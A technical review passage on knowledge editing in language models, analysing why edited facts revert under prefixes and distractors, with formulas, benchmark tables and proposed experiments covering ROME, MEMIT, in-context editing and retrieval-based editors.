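A model can return to an original answer only if it gave that answer before the edit. Benchmarks take the original answer from a dataset, and the model may never have given it. Ma and colleagues measured how often unedited models completed the benchmark prompts with the original answer. They also tried adding demonstrations (worked examples of the same kind of fact) and an instruction to answer with an entity.

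| Unedited model | CounterFact, bare prompt | CounterFact, with demonstrations | zsRE, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 31.8 | 57.0 | 20.9 |
| GPT-J | 29.5 | 47.9 | – |
| GPT-2 XL | 18.2 | 34.5 | 7.1 |

Llama-2-7B-chat gave the original answer to fewer than a third of CounterFact's bare prompts. With demonstrations, it did so for 57.0%, so it knew more of the facts than its answers to the bare prompts showed but had often continued the sentence in some other way.

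Before editing, the models also sometimes had no preference for the original answer. Ma and colleagues compared the perplexity of the two answers, which measures how unexpected text is to a model. In unedited Llama, the new answer's perplexity was no higher than the original's in 16.2% of CounterFact records and 43.3% of zsRE records (their appendix gives 15.1% and 35.7%). Some of these edits would therefore pass the probability comparison without being made.

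On zsRE, edit success fell by 75 points after the profile, and the ROME-edited model gave the original answer to 19.7% of questions. That is almost as often as unedited Llama, which gave it to 20.9% of the same questions without the profile. Some of the apparent third answers may also be reversions, because the dataset's original answer may differ from the one Llama gave before the edit. For example, if Llama had wrongly answered that the Dehkhoda Dictionary was in Arabic, and the edited model went back to "Arabic" after a profile, the scoring would count a third answer because the dataset lists "Persian".

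On CounterFact, the unedited model gave the original answer to 31.8% of bare prompts, and the KN-edited model gave it to 32.8% of rewordings. These similar rates also support using KN as a stand-in for an unedited model. There is no KN result for zsRE, so there is no estimate of how often an unedited model would give zsRE's original answers after a profile.

Park and colleagues don't report how many of CHED's facts the unedited models knew. Unedited Llama-3 answered 48.1% of questions about neighbouring subjects correctly, and Mistral 40.3%, which suggests they may have known only about half of the edited facts too. Yan and colleagues' experiments and the main ones in *SUIT* use only facts that the unedited model already answered correctly, but they don't separate reversions to the original answer from other errors.

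### A test that would separate these cases

Park and Jo advise reading scores on neighbouring subjects relative to the score before editing, because a generated answer also depends on what the model could recall in the first place. The same logic applies to reversion. A suitable experiment would run as follows:

1. Ask the unedited model each question with no prefix, and record its own answer alongside the dataset's. Gu and colleagues also discard answers that change when the model reads a passage it wrote itself, which would remove facts it barely holds.
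2. Ask the unedited model again with the prefix in front.
3. Edit the fact, then repeat both questions.
4. Sort each reply by the first answer it gives: the new answer, the model's own earlier answer, a third answer, or none. Record later mentions separately.

Let e₀ and eₚ be the shares of replies in which the edited model gives its earlier answer without and with the prefix, and let uₚ be the share for the unedited model with the prefix. The extent of reversion is then

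R = (eₚ − e₀) / (uₚ − e₀)

R is 0 if the prefix brings back none of the earlier answers, and 1 if the edited model gives them as often as an unedited model. If KN stands in for the unedited model and e₀ comes from the rewordings, the CounterFact figures after a profile give an R of roughly 0.5 for ROME and 0.26 for MEMIT. These values are rough because they use the dataset's original answers and prompts with different wording.

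Another prefix, naming a third answer, is needed to tell whether the edited model is recalling the original answer or copying it from the prefix. For Michael Jordan, it could be "He started playing tennis in high school." If the model answers "tennis" after this prefix about as often as it answers "basketball" after the same sentence with "basketball" in it, the prefix is supplying the answer. If it answers "basketball" far more often, the old fact is probably contributing.

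Part of this would need little new work, because Park and colleagues have already run unedited Llama-3, Mistral and GPT-J on all six kinds of CHED prefix. They report only how often those outputs pass the test for the new answer. Counting the original answer in the same outputs would give uₚ for the whole benchmark.

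## Why does earlier text bring the original answer back?

Some of the failures after a prefix are real returns to the original answer, so the old fact must still be able to reach the output. If an edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer and a sentence about FIBA comes before the prompt, the original answer could return in two ways. The sentence could change the key vector at "Jordan", so that the edited layer supplies less of the new answer (key shift). Or the edited layer could work as well as before, while the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word, picks up "basketball" from "FIBA" (direct reading). Experiments that alter a model's internal states suggest that the two happen together.

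### How a shifted key weakens an edit

ROME's update rule determines exactly what a shifted key does at the edited layer. The rule is Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*). W and Ŵ are the weight matrices before and after the edit, k* and v* are the subject's recorded key and its new value, and C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so aᵀb is a single number.

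Suppose a prompt produces the key k at the subject's last token. C is symmetric, so (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk equals kᵀC⁻¹k*, and multiplying Ŵ by k gives:

Ŵk = Wk + m(k)(v* − Wk*), where m(k) = (kᵀC⁻¹k*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Without the edit, the layer would return Wk. The full change from the edit is v* − Wk*, and the match m(k) sets how much of that change the prompt receives. When k = k*, the match is 1 and the layer returns exactly v*. When the match is 0, the layer behaves as if it were unedited. The C⁻¹ in the formula gives less weight to directions in which keys vary a lot in ordinary text. For a single MEMIT edit, the same ratio appears at each edited layer, multiplied by a constant below 1. With many edits at once, the terms for different facts mix.

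If the prefix barely changes what the old weights return, so that Wk ≈ Wk*, the layer's output is roughly m(k) parts new value and 1 − m(k) parts old value. Weakening the edit therefore increases the old value's share, which is why key shift predicts a return to the original answer and not just a loss of the new one.

Suppose "basketball" leads "soccer" by 4 logits before the edit. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token, and this lead makes "basketball" about 55 times as probable as "soccer". Suppose also that the full edit adds 9 logits to "soccer", and that the added amount is proportional to the match, m(k). "Soccer" then wins only while 9 × m(k) is more than 4, so the edit fails once the match drops below 4/9, or about 0.44.

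| Match | Logits added to "soccer" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9.0 | "soccer" leads by 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 7.2 | "soccer" leads by 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | "soccer" leads by 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 3.6 | "basketball" leads by 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | "basketball" leads by 2.2 |

In a real model, the later layers don't respond in exact proportion, so the threshold won't be this neat. But the example shows how an edit can lose half its strength without a change in the model's top answer, then fail after a slightly larger shift.

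### How far keys move

Yan and colleagues measured the shift on 100 CounterFact facts with Llama-2. They compared the original key at layer 5, the layer that ROME edits, with the key after each of three changes to the prompt. They scaled the similarity so that the original key scores 1.0 against itself, which makes it essentially the match defined above. With 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text in front of the prompt, the similarity fell to between 0.2 and 0.9. Rewording the subject's name or shuffling its tokens usually brought it below 0.4, and sometimes to the level of a random key.

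ROME's success rates fall in the same order, least after the long text and most with a shuffled subject. That fits key shift, but it is only a comparison of three averages. It would be much stronger evidence if the individual prompts that failed were the ones with the lowest similarity, but Yan and colleagues don't report whether they were. Rewording and shuffling both tend to push similarity below 0.4, yet their success rates differ by 48 points. Either small differences within that low range matter a great deal, or something besides the match decides the outcome.

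About nine in ten edits survived text that could cut the similarity to 0.2, probably because ROME's edits are much stronger than they need to be on the bare prompt. The success rate doesn't measure this margin. *One Mask to Rule Them All* gives an idea of its size in GPT-2 XL, where original answers had an average probability of 4.5% before editing and new answers had 86.6% after a ROME edit. Yan and colleagues also found that the value vectors ROME writes into Llama-2-7B are much larger than the ones they replace.

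An analysis by Park and colleagues also fits key shift, although they interpret it differently. They made 1,000 edits with MEMIT, put 15 CHED prefixes in front of each edited subject, and recorded the model's internal state at the subject's last token. On average, these states were further apart after editing than before, and the gap tended to grow in later layers. Park and colleagues see a risk of overfitting to particular contexts, but the formula for Ŵk gives a simpler explanation. Before the edit, the layer's outputs under two prefixes i and j differ by W(kᵢ − kⱼ). The edit adds (m(kᵢ) − m(kⱼ))(v* − Wk*) to that difference, and this term is large whenever the edit is strong and the match varies from prefix to prefix. So the states should usually spread out even without overfitting. The analysis doesn't establish that the spread causes failures, because Park and colleagues don't compare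 the distances for prompts that failed and prompts that passed.

### Why the old fact is still there to return

Yan and colleagues' additive account of editing, in which the old association survives the edit, rests on how a layer stores facts. It holds far more pairs of keys and values than a key has dimensions, so any new key is a weighted mix of stored keys, and the layer returns the same mix of stored values. An edit appends one more pair, after which the layer returns:

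v = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ + α*v*

Here the vᵢ are the old values, the αᵢ are their weights, and α* is the weight of the new value. The sum still contains all the old terms.

The argument assumes that the edit leaves every stored pair intact, that the stored keys span every dimension, and that the keys for different wordings of the same fact do too. To work out how strong the new value has to be, Yan and colleagues connect the edited layer to the output through a single attention layer and ignore everything else between them. With this simplification, the edit must add more than ε₁ + ε₂ logits, where ε₁ is the original answer's lead before the edit and ε₂ is the lead the new answer should have afterwards. In the invented example, ε₁ is 4 and ε₂ is 5.

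In a ROME edit, the change v* − Wk* subtracts the old value as well as adding the new one, so the edited layer returns none of the old value when the key is exactly k*. But both the subtraction and the addition shrink as the key matches k* less closely, and the subtraction applies to only one layer.

*One Mask to Rule Them All* tests the claim more directly by training a mask on 3,000 CounterFact edits and evaluating it on 1,700 others from the same ten relations. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, setting 10% of the edited layer's weights to zero made the original answer more probable than the new one in 82% of the unseen cases, up from 0.2% before masking, and the model's top prediction matched the unedited model's in 77%. For MEMIT, removing 4.5% of the weights in one edited layer reversed 74% of the unseen edits. The mask is the same for every fact, so it can hardly contain the individual answers.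 The result supports key shift and direct reading about equally, since both require the old fact, or at least its associations, to have survived the edit.

### Does the model take the answer from the prefix?

The direct-reading explanation is based on the iPhone case, where Park and colleagues saw "Apple" gradually emerge in the later layers. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to its internal state after an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. This is a single illustrative case, and the logit lens can't identify the source of an answer, only when it emerges. "Apple" could have come from "iPhone" or from whatever the model still associates with "Cook".

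To get evidence from more than one case, Park and colleagues measured attention. Each attention part contains many heads, and each head divides a total weight of 1 among the current token and the earlier ones. A token's weight determines how much information flows from it. Park and colleagues averaged the weights from the prompt's last token to each word of the prefix, over all layers and heads, and counted how often the hop word had the highest average. They put the chance level at 21%, because a hop word makes up about 3 of a prefix's 14 tokens on average. The table shows how often the hop word ranked highest in Llama-3, in percent. CoRE is a variant of MEMIT that Park and colleagues designed to resist prefixes, and the last two columns appear to show results for random words instead of hop words.

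| Editor | Original answer's hop word, plain text | Original answer's hop word, user's turn | New answer's hop word, plain text | New answer's hop word, user's turn | Random word, plain text | Random word, user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 68.9 | 67.1 | 71.5 | 40.6 | 53.7 |
| MEMIT | 59.1 | 69.7 | 68.5 | 75.1 | 44.7 | 60.8 |
| PMET | 69.8 | 74.5 | 73.6 | 76.4 | 48.8 | 60.2 |
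| JEEP | 72.7 | 77.6 | 73.8 | 77.5 | 56.3 | 65.0 |
| EMMET | 54.3 | 58.0 | 58.7 | 63.8 | 38.9 | 47.4 |
| CoRE | 57.8 | 65.9 | 68.8 | 74.5 | 46.6 | 58.0 |

Hop words draw a lot of attention even in the unedited model. But random words also rank first there about 41% of the time, nearly twice the stated chance level of 21%, so much of the excess over chance has nothing to do with relevance. Park and colleagues also sum the attention to all of a hop word's tokens, which favours longer words and probably makes the 21% baseline too low.

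Park and colleagues say that CoRE is robust because the model pays less attention to the original answer's hop words after the edit. The share falls from 61.8% to 57.8%. But MEMIT lowers it almost as much, to 59.1%, and is much less robust. On GPT-J, all five editors lowered the share for every kind of word, so the score there mostly reflects a general effect of editing.

### Why attention weights don't establish a cause

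An attention weight shows how much of a token's information a head passes on, but not what that information is or what later layers do with it. In every row of the table, the new answer's hop words come first at least about as often as the original answer's, yet they harm the edit far less. The attention is similar, but the effect depends on what the model associates with the word.

Moving a sentence with the original answer's hop word into the user's turn raised the share of attention on that word by about 11 points for MEMIT and lowered its success rate by 12.6 points. When random words replaced the hop word, the attention share rose by 16 points, but success fell by only 3 points. This weakens the evidence that attention to the word causes the failure.

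Averaging over every layer and head also hides the few heads that may matter. The score ranks only words in the prefix, so it doesn't measure attention to "Cook", where the edit is stored. A hop word could rank first in the prefix while the last token takes most of its information from the subject.

Showing what causes the original answer to return requires changing something inside the model and checking whether the answer changes. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba.

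### Experiments that alter the model's internal states

Xie and colleagues used facts that the unedited models knew and put one of three prefixes before the prompt: a Wikipedia summary of the original answer, repetitions of the original answer, or a question containing the whole original fact, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" They kept the cases where the model reverted. On these cases, with the Wikipedia summary in front, Llama-3 gave the original answer 55.0% of the time with ROME, 52.8% with MEMIT and 72.5% with AlphaEdit. Because the cases were selected this way, the figures can't be used to estimate how often edits revert in general, but they include plenty of reversions to study.

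The main experiment runs the edited model twice, once on the bare prompt and once with the prefix. It then repeats the bare run but copies in one internal state from the run with the prefix, layer by layer:

1. Copying the state at the subject's last token had its main effect in the earlier layers. It lowered the probability of the new answer substantially, but the original answer did not overtake it.
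2. Copying the state at the last token of the prompt had its main effect in the later layers. There the original answer did overtake the new one.

The result at the subject's last token is good evidence for the weakening half of key shift, because the rest of the bare prompt is unchanged and the prefix can act only through the subject's state. The logit lens also showed a lower probability for the new answer at the subject in layers 5 to 15 when a prefix was present. The original answer ranked behind the new one in the early layers, so Xie and colleagues conclude that the prefix blocks the new fact there without building up the old one. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the copying result, because the logit lens is less reliable in early layers, where states are still far from the form the output step expects.

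The result at the last token is harder to interpret. By the later layers, the state at that token already combines everything the model has gathered, including a weakened signal from the subject. Copying that state from the run with the prefix carries over the run's whole result, whichever route produced it.

Xie and colleagues therefore looked for attention heads that bring the original answer to the last token. They selected heads whose output, read through the logit lens, gave the original answer a probability above 10%, then switched those heads off. The table shows the average probability of each answer before and after.

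| Model | Editor | Original answer, before | Original answer, after | New answer, before | New answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 57.2 | 35.6 | 16.5 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 56.9 | 37.4 | 15.7 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 57.8 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 57.5 | 32.4 | 12.2 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ROME | 55.7 | 40.0 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MEMIT | 55.0 | 37.3 | 13.8 | 22.2 |

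Switching off the heads removed between 28% and 44% of the original answer's probability, so they contribute to the reversion. But the original answer stayed ahead in every row, and the new answer recovered only 3 to 14 points. If the heads were the only cause and the edit were still at full strength, the new answer should have recovered much more.

They then split each head's output into components and found that a small share of them carried most of the original answer. For one head in layer 27 of Llama-3, edited with ROME, the top 5% of components put the original answer among the five most likely tokens in 64.4% of cases, and the new answer in 4.6%. This result is partly due to the selection procedure, which picks components because they promote the original answer. Removing the top 10% of components lowered the original answer's average probability from 61.4% to 48.6%, which is better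 evidence that these components matter.

None of this shows that the heads take the original answer from the prefix. They could equally be taking it from the subject's position, where traces of the old fact survive. All three prefixes are also about the original answer, and at least two name it, so the heads may just be copying the word. CHED's hop-word sentences would be a better test because they almost never contain the original answer.

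### Why relevant text does more harm than random text

Direct reading explains the relevance effect more naturally. "FIBA" suggests basketball and a random word does not, so only "FIBA" raises the original answer's score. Direct reading also explains why the original answer's hop words damage the edit more than the subject's do, and why hop words for the new answer make even an unedited model more likely to give it. It does not explain the damage from random Wikipedia text, although some of that may be instability that unedited models also show.

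Key shift accounts for the damage from random text, but it explains the effect of relevance only if relevant text moves the subject's key further from k*. No published experiment seems to have compared how far relevant and random prefixes of the same length move it. Park and colleagues found indirect evidence of a possible difference. In the third layer of Llama-3, value vectors at the subject varied considerably more across prefixes built from the subject, the original answer and the new answer than across MEMIT's usual openings, such as "The" or "Therefore". But this result shows how much the vectors vary between prefixes, not how far each prefix moves the key from k*, and the comparison is with MEMIT's openings, not random sentences.

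The two effects can also add up. In the invented example, if the prefix adds p logits to the original answer's lead, the edit fails when 9 × m(k) is less than 4 + p.

| Prefix | Match | p | Logits added by the edit | Logits needed | Edit holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.6 | 0 | 5.4 | 4 | Yes |
| Relevant | 0.6 | 2 | 5.4 | 6 | No |
| Relevant, with no key shift | 1.0 | 2 | 9.0 | 6 | Yes |

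The relevant prefix undoes the edit even though neither the shifted key nor the added logits would have done so alone. Here, repairing either one would restore the edit, so a researcher who tests only one repair could attribute the whole effect to the one cause that repair addresses.

### An experiment that could decide

Xie and colleagues showed that a subject's state from a prompt with a prefix can weaken an edit that was working. The more informative test goes the other way and tries to rescue an edit that has failed. ROME suits it best because it changes only one layer:

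1. Choose facts that the unedited model answers correctly, and edit them one at a time. Test each with no prefix, with a CHED sentence about the original answer, and with a random sentence of the same length.
2. Record the match for every prompt, and check whether the edits that fail are the ones with the lowest match.
3. Rerun the failures with the subject's key at the edited layer replaced by its key from the bare prompt. The rest of the model can still use the prefix, so if the new answer returns, key shift was necessary for the failure.
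4. Rerun the failures with the shifted key left in place, but block attention to the prefix from every token after the subject, and from the subject itself beyond the edited layer. If the new answer returns now, direct reading was necessary.
5. Apply both changes together, to find failures that need both repairs.

The blocking in step 4 has to cover every later token because words between the subject and the end of the prompt, such as "who works for", could pass on information from the prefix. Blocking attention can also disrupt a model for unrelated reasons, so step 4 needs to be run on the unedited model too. If step 4 restored many more edits after CHED sentences than after random ones, while step 3 helped about equally with both, direct reading would explain the relevance effect.

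### When the edit is too strong

Edited models also make the opposite error and give the new answer where it doesn't belong. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe a GPT-J model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in New York, which then tends to put the Pyramids there too. They edited 1,683 facts one at a time and tested each edit on two kinds of prompt that mention the edited subject. One kind asks about a different property of the subject, as in "The color of Eiffel Tower is". The other states the edited fact before asking about a related subject, as in "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in". A model passes if it gives the right answer a higher probability than the edit's new answer.

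| Model | Test | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | PMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | Other property | 79.7 | 11.9 | 25.8 | 27.7 |
| GPT-J (6B) | Neighbour after edited fact | 62.0 | 30.4 | 38.0 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | Other property | 92.7 | 29.4 | 17.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | Neighbour after edited fact | 64.3 | 52.2 | 30.6 | 32.1 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | Other property | 83.8 | 15.1 | 35.2 | 12.3 |
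| GPT-NeoX (20B) | Neighbour after edited fact | 58.3 | 8.8 | 16.2 | 7.4 |

The usual neighbour test, which puts nothing before the question, hardly detects the problem. On GPT-J, ROME scores 80.3% and the unedited model scores 82.4%. When the edited fact comes before the question, the prefix alone causes some of the damage, lowering unedited GPT-J from 82.4% to 62.0%, and the edit causes the rest.

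Wang and colleagues trace the error to attention. After an edit, the last token gives more weight to the subject. In the heads where this increase was greatest, its size correlated with the wrong answer's probability (0.55 on the neighbour test and 0.53 on the other-property test). When they restored the unedited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers of the edited model, the wrong answer's probability fell by 54.0% on one test and 89.6% on the other. CHED's attention score lacks this kind of causal evidence.

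Edits seem to work partly because of the extra attention. *One Mask to Rule Them All* finds that the mask reverses edits by removing this attention in later layers, and that applying the mask before the edit lowers editing success from 98% to 38%. The same strong signal at the subject can therefore override a question about the Louvre but be too weak after a sentence about FIBA.

Making the signal stronger doesn't solve this. If the edit in the invented example added 18 logits instead of 9, it would survive until the match fell to 0.22. But it would also add 5.4 logits towards "soccer" for a different athlete whose key had a match of 0.3. That is enough to overturn a 4-logit lead for his real sport, whereas the weaker edit would add only 2.7. An edit can be both robust and specific only if the subject's key, after any prefix, stays closer to k* than other subjects' keys do. Yan and colleagues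 searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated keys close to those of CounterFact subjects and found many. One of the closest to Michael Jordan's was the key at "Kobe", in a passage about reaching 10,000 career assists.

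## What do irrelevant documents do when the edit is itself in the prompt?

In-context editing puts the new answer in the prompt as a line of text, so a distracting passage competes with that line rather than weakening the edit by shifting a key, as happens with ROME. Systems that hold many edits usually store them outside the model and retrieve a few for each question, so the competing text is often other edits.

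Suppose a prompt lists two updates, that Tim Cook works for Amazon and that Sundar Pichai works for Netflix, and then asks which city is home to Tim Cook's employer. The correct answer is "Seattle". A model that answers "Cupertino" has missed the update and reverted to the original fact that Cook works for Apple. A model can also make errors that aren't reversions, such as using the line about Pichai and answering "Los Gatos", or using the right line but recalling the wrong city for Amazon.

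IKE held up best in Ma and colleagues' tests, but each prompt contained only one new fact to apply. IKE-style prompts also include examples of related facts that should stay the same. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that too many unhelpful examples of this kind can make a model revert to its outdated memory, and proposes choosing the examples separately for each question.

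### Multi-hop questions with irrelevant edits

*Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, September 2025) contains the most detailed test of irrelevant edits and introduces the method Reason-KE. The test uses MQuAKE-CF-3k, a set of 3,000 questions that each require a chain of two to four facts, with between one and four of them edited. One example places Roblin Park in New South Wales and asks for the capital of the state where the park lies. The model has to take the state from the prompt and recall that its capital is Sydney.

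Wu and colleagues added distractors by searching for facts similar to each relevant one and putting edited versions of those facts in the list. The distractors are thus false updates about other subjects. In one list, the relevant edit is that NASA produced the Volkswagen Caddy, and the irrelevant ones are that SpaceX produced the Ford Taunus V4 engine and the Tu-2.

The paper labels its three conditions 0, 2 and 4 distractors but defines these numbers inconsistently. According to a figure caption, two or four irrelevant facts accompany each relevant one. According to the method section and appendix, the conditions add zero, one or two irrelevant facts per relevant one, which would total 2 and 4 only for questions with two relevant facts. In the 4-distractor condition, a question with four relevant facts would come with 16 distractors under the caption's definition and 8 under the other.

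Wu and colleagues compared Reason-KE with ROME and four methods that leave the model's weights alone:

- MeLLo splits a question into sub-questions and retrieves an edited fact for each.
- PokeMQA works similarly but adds a trained detector that judges whether an edit applies.
- EditCoT has the model write out its reasoning, which a trained editor then revises using retrieved facts.
- RAE retrieves facts through a knowledge graph and prunes those that look irrelevant.

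The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over the three chain lengths.

| Method | No distractors | "2 distractors" | "4 distractors" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 8.8 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| MeLLo | 43.5 | 36.9 | 35.7 |
| PokeMQA | 53.8 | 47.1 | 45.6 |
| EditCoT | 62.6 | 32.6 | 33.9 |
| RAE | 78.8 | 71.0 | 67.9 |
| Reason-KE | 93.8 | 89.2 | 87.5 |

Most of the harm comes from the first distractors, and doubling their number adds little. EditCoT loses almost half its accuracy. ROME is unaffected, but it answers fewer than one question in ten correctly even without distractors, so its accuracy could not fall much. MeLLo and PokeMQA ran on DeepSeek-V3 because they did badly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the much smaller model used for the other rows. The table is therefore better for comparing how much accuracy each method loses than for deciding which method is best.

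Chain length matters too. Reason-KE's accuracy barely moved on two-fact questions (97.0% to 96.7%) but fell from 95.6% to 81.1% on four-fact ones.

### What Reason-KE trains the model to do

Reason-KE fine-tunes the model on 9,218 worked examples that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote for questions in the larger MQuAKE-CF set. Each example goes through four steps before giving the answer:

1. Restate the updated facts.
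2. Judge whether each one bears on the question.
3. Apply the relevant facts and ignore the rest.
4. Reason from the applied facts to the answer.

Nine in ten examples contain no distractors, and the rest contain two or four. Wu and colleagues removed parts of this recipe to see which mattered:

| Training examples | No distractors | "2 distractors" | "4 distractors" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 93.8 | 89.2 | 87.5 |
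| None with distractors | 93.5 | 88.4 | 86.2 |
| Without the step of applying or ignoring facts | 87.8 | 74.7 | 73.7 |
| Answers only, no reasoning | 92.0 | 50.6 | 38.4 |

A model trained to answer directly does almost as well as the full version on a clean list but loses more than 50 points when distractors are added. Training on lists with distractors contributes only about one point, so nearly all the resistance comes from writing out the reasoning. It is unclear how much of that needs training, because the comparison leaves out the obvious untrained baseline, plain Qwen given the same list and told to reason step by step. Wu and colleagues state that the training and test sets share no data points, which matters because both come from the same benchmark.

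### Did the errors return to the original answer?

Wu and colleagues report only whether an answer was correct, so their results don't separate returns to the original answer from other errors.

In 1,852 of the 3,000 questions, the final answer is itself one of the edited facts' objects, so it appears in the prompt. Reason-KE scored 97.1% on these questions without distractors and 96.7% with four. If the same runs produced the overall scores, its accuracy on the other 1,148 questions with four distractors was:

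(3,000 × 87.53 − 1,852 × 96.71) / 1,148 ≈ 72.7%

The same calculation gives 88.6% with no distractors. The overall loss of 6.3 points therefore combines almost no loss where the prompt contains the answer with a loss of about 16 points where it does not, and the model must apply the edit and then recall something from memory. RAE loses about 13 points in the second group, but it starts much lower, so Reason-KE's advantage there is its higher accuracy, not a smaller drop.

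*Reason-KE++* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, November 2025), a follow-up to Reason-KE, shows one error that Reason-KE made when asked where the maker of the Volkswagen Caddy has its headquarters. The model discarded the two distractor lines about SpaceX and accepted the edit naming NASA as the maker, but it placed NASA's headquarters in Houston instead of Washington, D.C. The paper presents this as memory overriding the edit. However, the model followed the edit and got an unedited fact wrong. Houston is neither Volkswagen's home nor the distractors' answer, so this error is not a reversion.

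Reason-KE++ adds reinforcement learning that rewards correct intermediate steps as well as the final answer. Its average accuracy was 98.4% without distractors and 93.4% with four distractors. Rewarding only the final answer raised average accuracy from 81.9% to 94.7%, but only 19.0% of the outputs split the question into the right number of steps, slightly fewer than before. Rewarding the steps too raised that share to 94.9% but raised accuracy only to 95.5%. A correct final answer is therefore poor evidence that the model applied the edit in the intended way.

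### Deciding whether any stored edit applies

Reason-KE's questions always need at least one of the listed edits. In use, most questions would need none, and an editor that retrieves the closest notes anyway will put irrelevant ones in front of the model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models*, designed EREN for this case. It stores each edit as a sentence in a notebook and handles a question in three steps:

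1. A retriever picks the five notes closest to the question.
2. The model reads them and either answers or replies "unanswerable".
3. If it replies "unanswerable", it gets the question again without the notes and answers from memory.

Chen and colleagues tested EREN on Google's instruction-tuned FLAN-T5-XL after 1,024 CounterFact edits. They also wrote harder unrelated questions that ask something else about the edited subject. For example, editing who the US president is should not change the answer to where the president lives. The table includes SERAC, SERAC trained with harder negative examples, and "one-step reading", in which the model answers directly from the retrieved notes. The first column gives the percentage of edits that succeeded, and the others give the percentage of unrelated questions whose answers stayed the same.

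| Method | Edit success | All unrelated questions | Neighbouring subject | Same subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 96.9 | 51.4 | 89.3 | 33.1 |
| SERAC, harder training | 93.9 | 75.3 | 89.4 | 63.4 |
| One-step reading | 98.4 | 24.5 | 13.7 | 25.1 |
| EREN | 96.9 | 96.8 | 97.0 | 95.9 |

(The last two columns don't combine consistently into the second, so they may come from a separate run.)

With one-step reading, irrelevant notes changed the answers to about three-quarters of the unrelated questions. Letting the model reject the notes nearly eliminated the problem but lowered edit success by 1.5 points. SERAC did worst when the question shared the edit's subject, probably because its classifier relies too much on the subject's name, as Chen and colleagues suggest. The classifier probably also caused some of SERAC's failures after long profiles.

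How well the rejection step works depends on the model. T5 without instruction tuning reached only half of EREN's combined score, mostly because irrelevant notes changed its answers. On HotpotQA questions that need several passages, retrieving more notes raised success from 38.9% to 70.7% but lowered the share of answers to unrelated questions that stayed the same from 95.7% to 89.1%.

In this design, a wrong "unanswerable" is the most direct way to bring back the old answer, because the question then goes to a model that has never seen the edit. Chen and colleagues don't count how often this happened. They do find that when EREN retrieves few notes, its success rate is well below the rate at which the retriever finds the right note, so the model sometimes had the new fact in its prompt and still failed to use it.

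### Distractors in unedited models

Models without any edits also lose accuracy when irrelevant documents surround a useful one. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, found that a related distractor can lower accuracy far more than a random one. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3% with no distractor, 85.0% with a random document and 37.4% with text written to resemble the question. The two kinds of distractor had similar effects on DeepSeek-R1, which scored 80.0%, 69.0% and 67.2% in the same conditions.

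The position of the relevant passage also affects accuracy. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) tested a model with 1.9 billion weights on questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Given only a passage containing the answer, it answered 55.1% correctly, as judged by another model. With four irrelevant passages added, accuracy was 45.7% when the useful passage came right before the question, 36.3% when it was in the middle and 36.7% when it came first. Wu and colleagues don't report where the relevant edit appeared in their lists, so position may account for some of the differences between questions.

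### Weight edits can impair the use of documents

Many deployed models retrieve documents, so a model may still have to judge them after its weights are edited. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, preprint, September 2026) tests whether a thousand weight edits affect that judgement on unedited facts. Its documents mostly contradict what the model remembers, whereas the distractors above concern other subjects.

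Anand edited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two settings of LoRA, one gentler than the other, making 1,000 CounterFact edits in sequence. The test questions shared no subjects with the edits, and Anand kept the 174 that the unedited model answered correctly with confidence. Each came with a passage that agreed with the model's memory, reported a genuine update, made a false claim, or made a false claim with unsupported authority. For a question q and passage c, the score is:

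M(q, c) = log P(y_alt | q, c) − log P(y_mem | q, c)

Here y_mem is the answer the unedited model gives from memory, and y_alt is a competing answer. A positive score means the model favours y_alt. Anand looked mainly at how much the scores vary between facts, because a model that weighs each case separately should follow the passage on some facts and its memory on others.

With false claims, the spread of scores fell by 36% after gentle LoRA and 38% after MEMIT, but only 2% after random weight changes of the same size as the edits. Anand then tested a system that answers only when the score is far from zero. Its error rate, averaged as it answers more and more questions, rose by 0.107 after gentle LoRA, 0.102 after MEMIT and 0.005 after the random changes. Among the most confident quarter of decisions, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

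The controls make general damage an unlikely explanation, at least for MEMIT. Random changes severe enough to cut the model's MMLU score from 62.8% to 37.3% raised the same measure by 0.088. MEMIT raised it by more but left MMLU at 60.5%. Gentle LoRA left MMLU unchanged but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text (its perplexity tripled).

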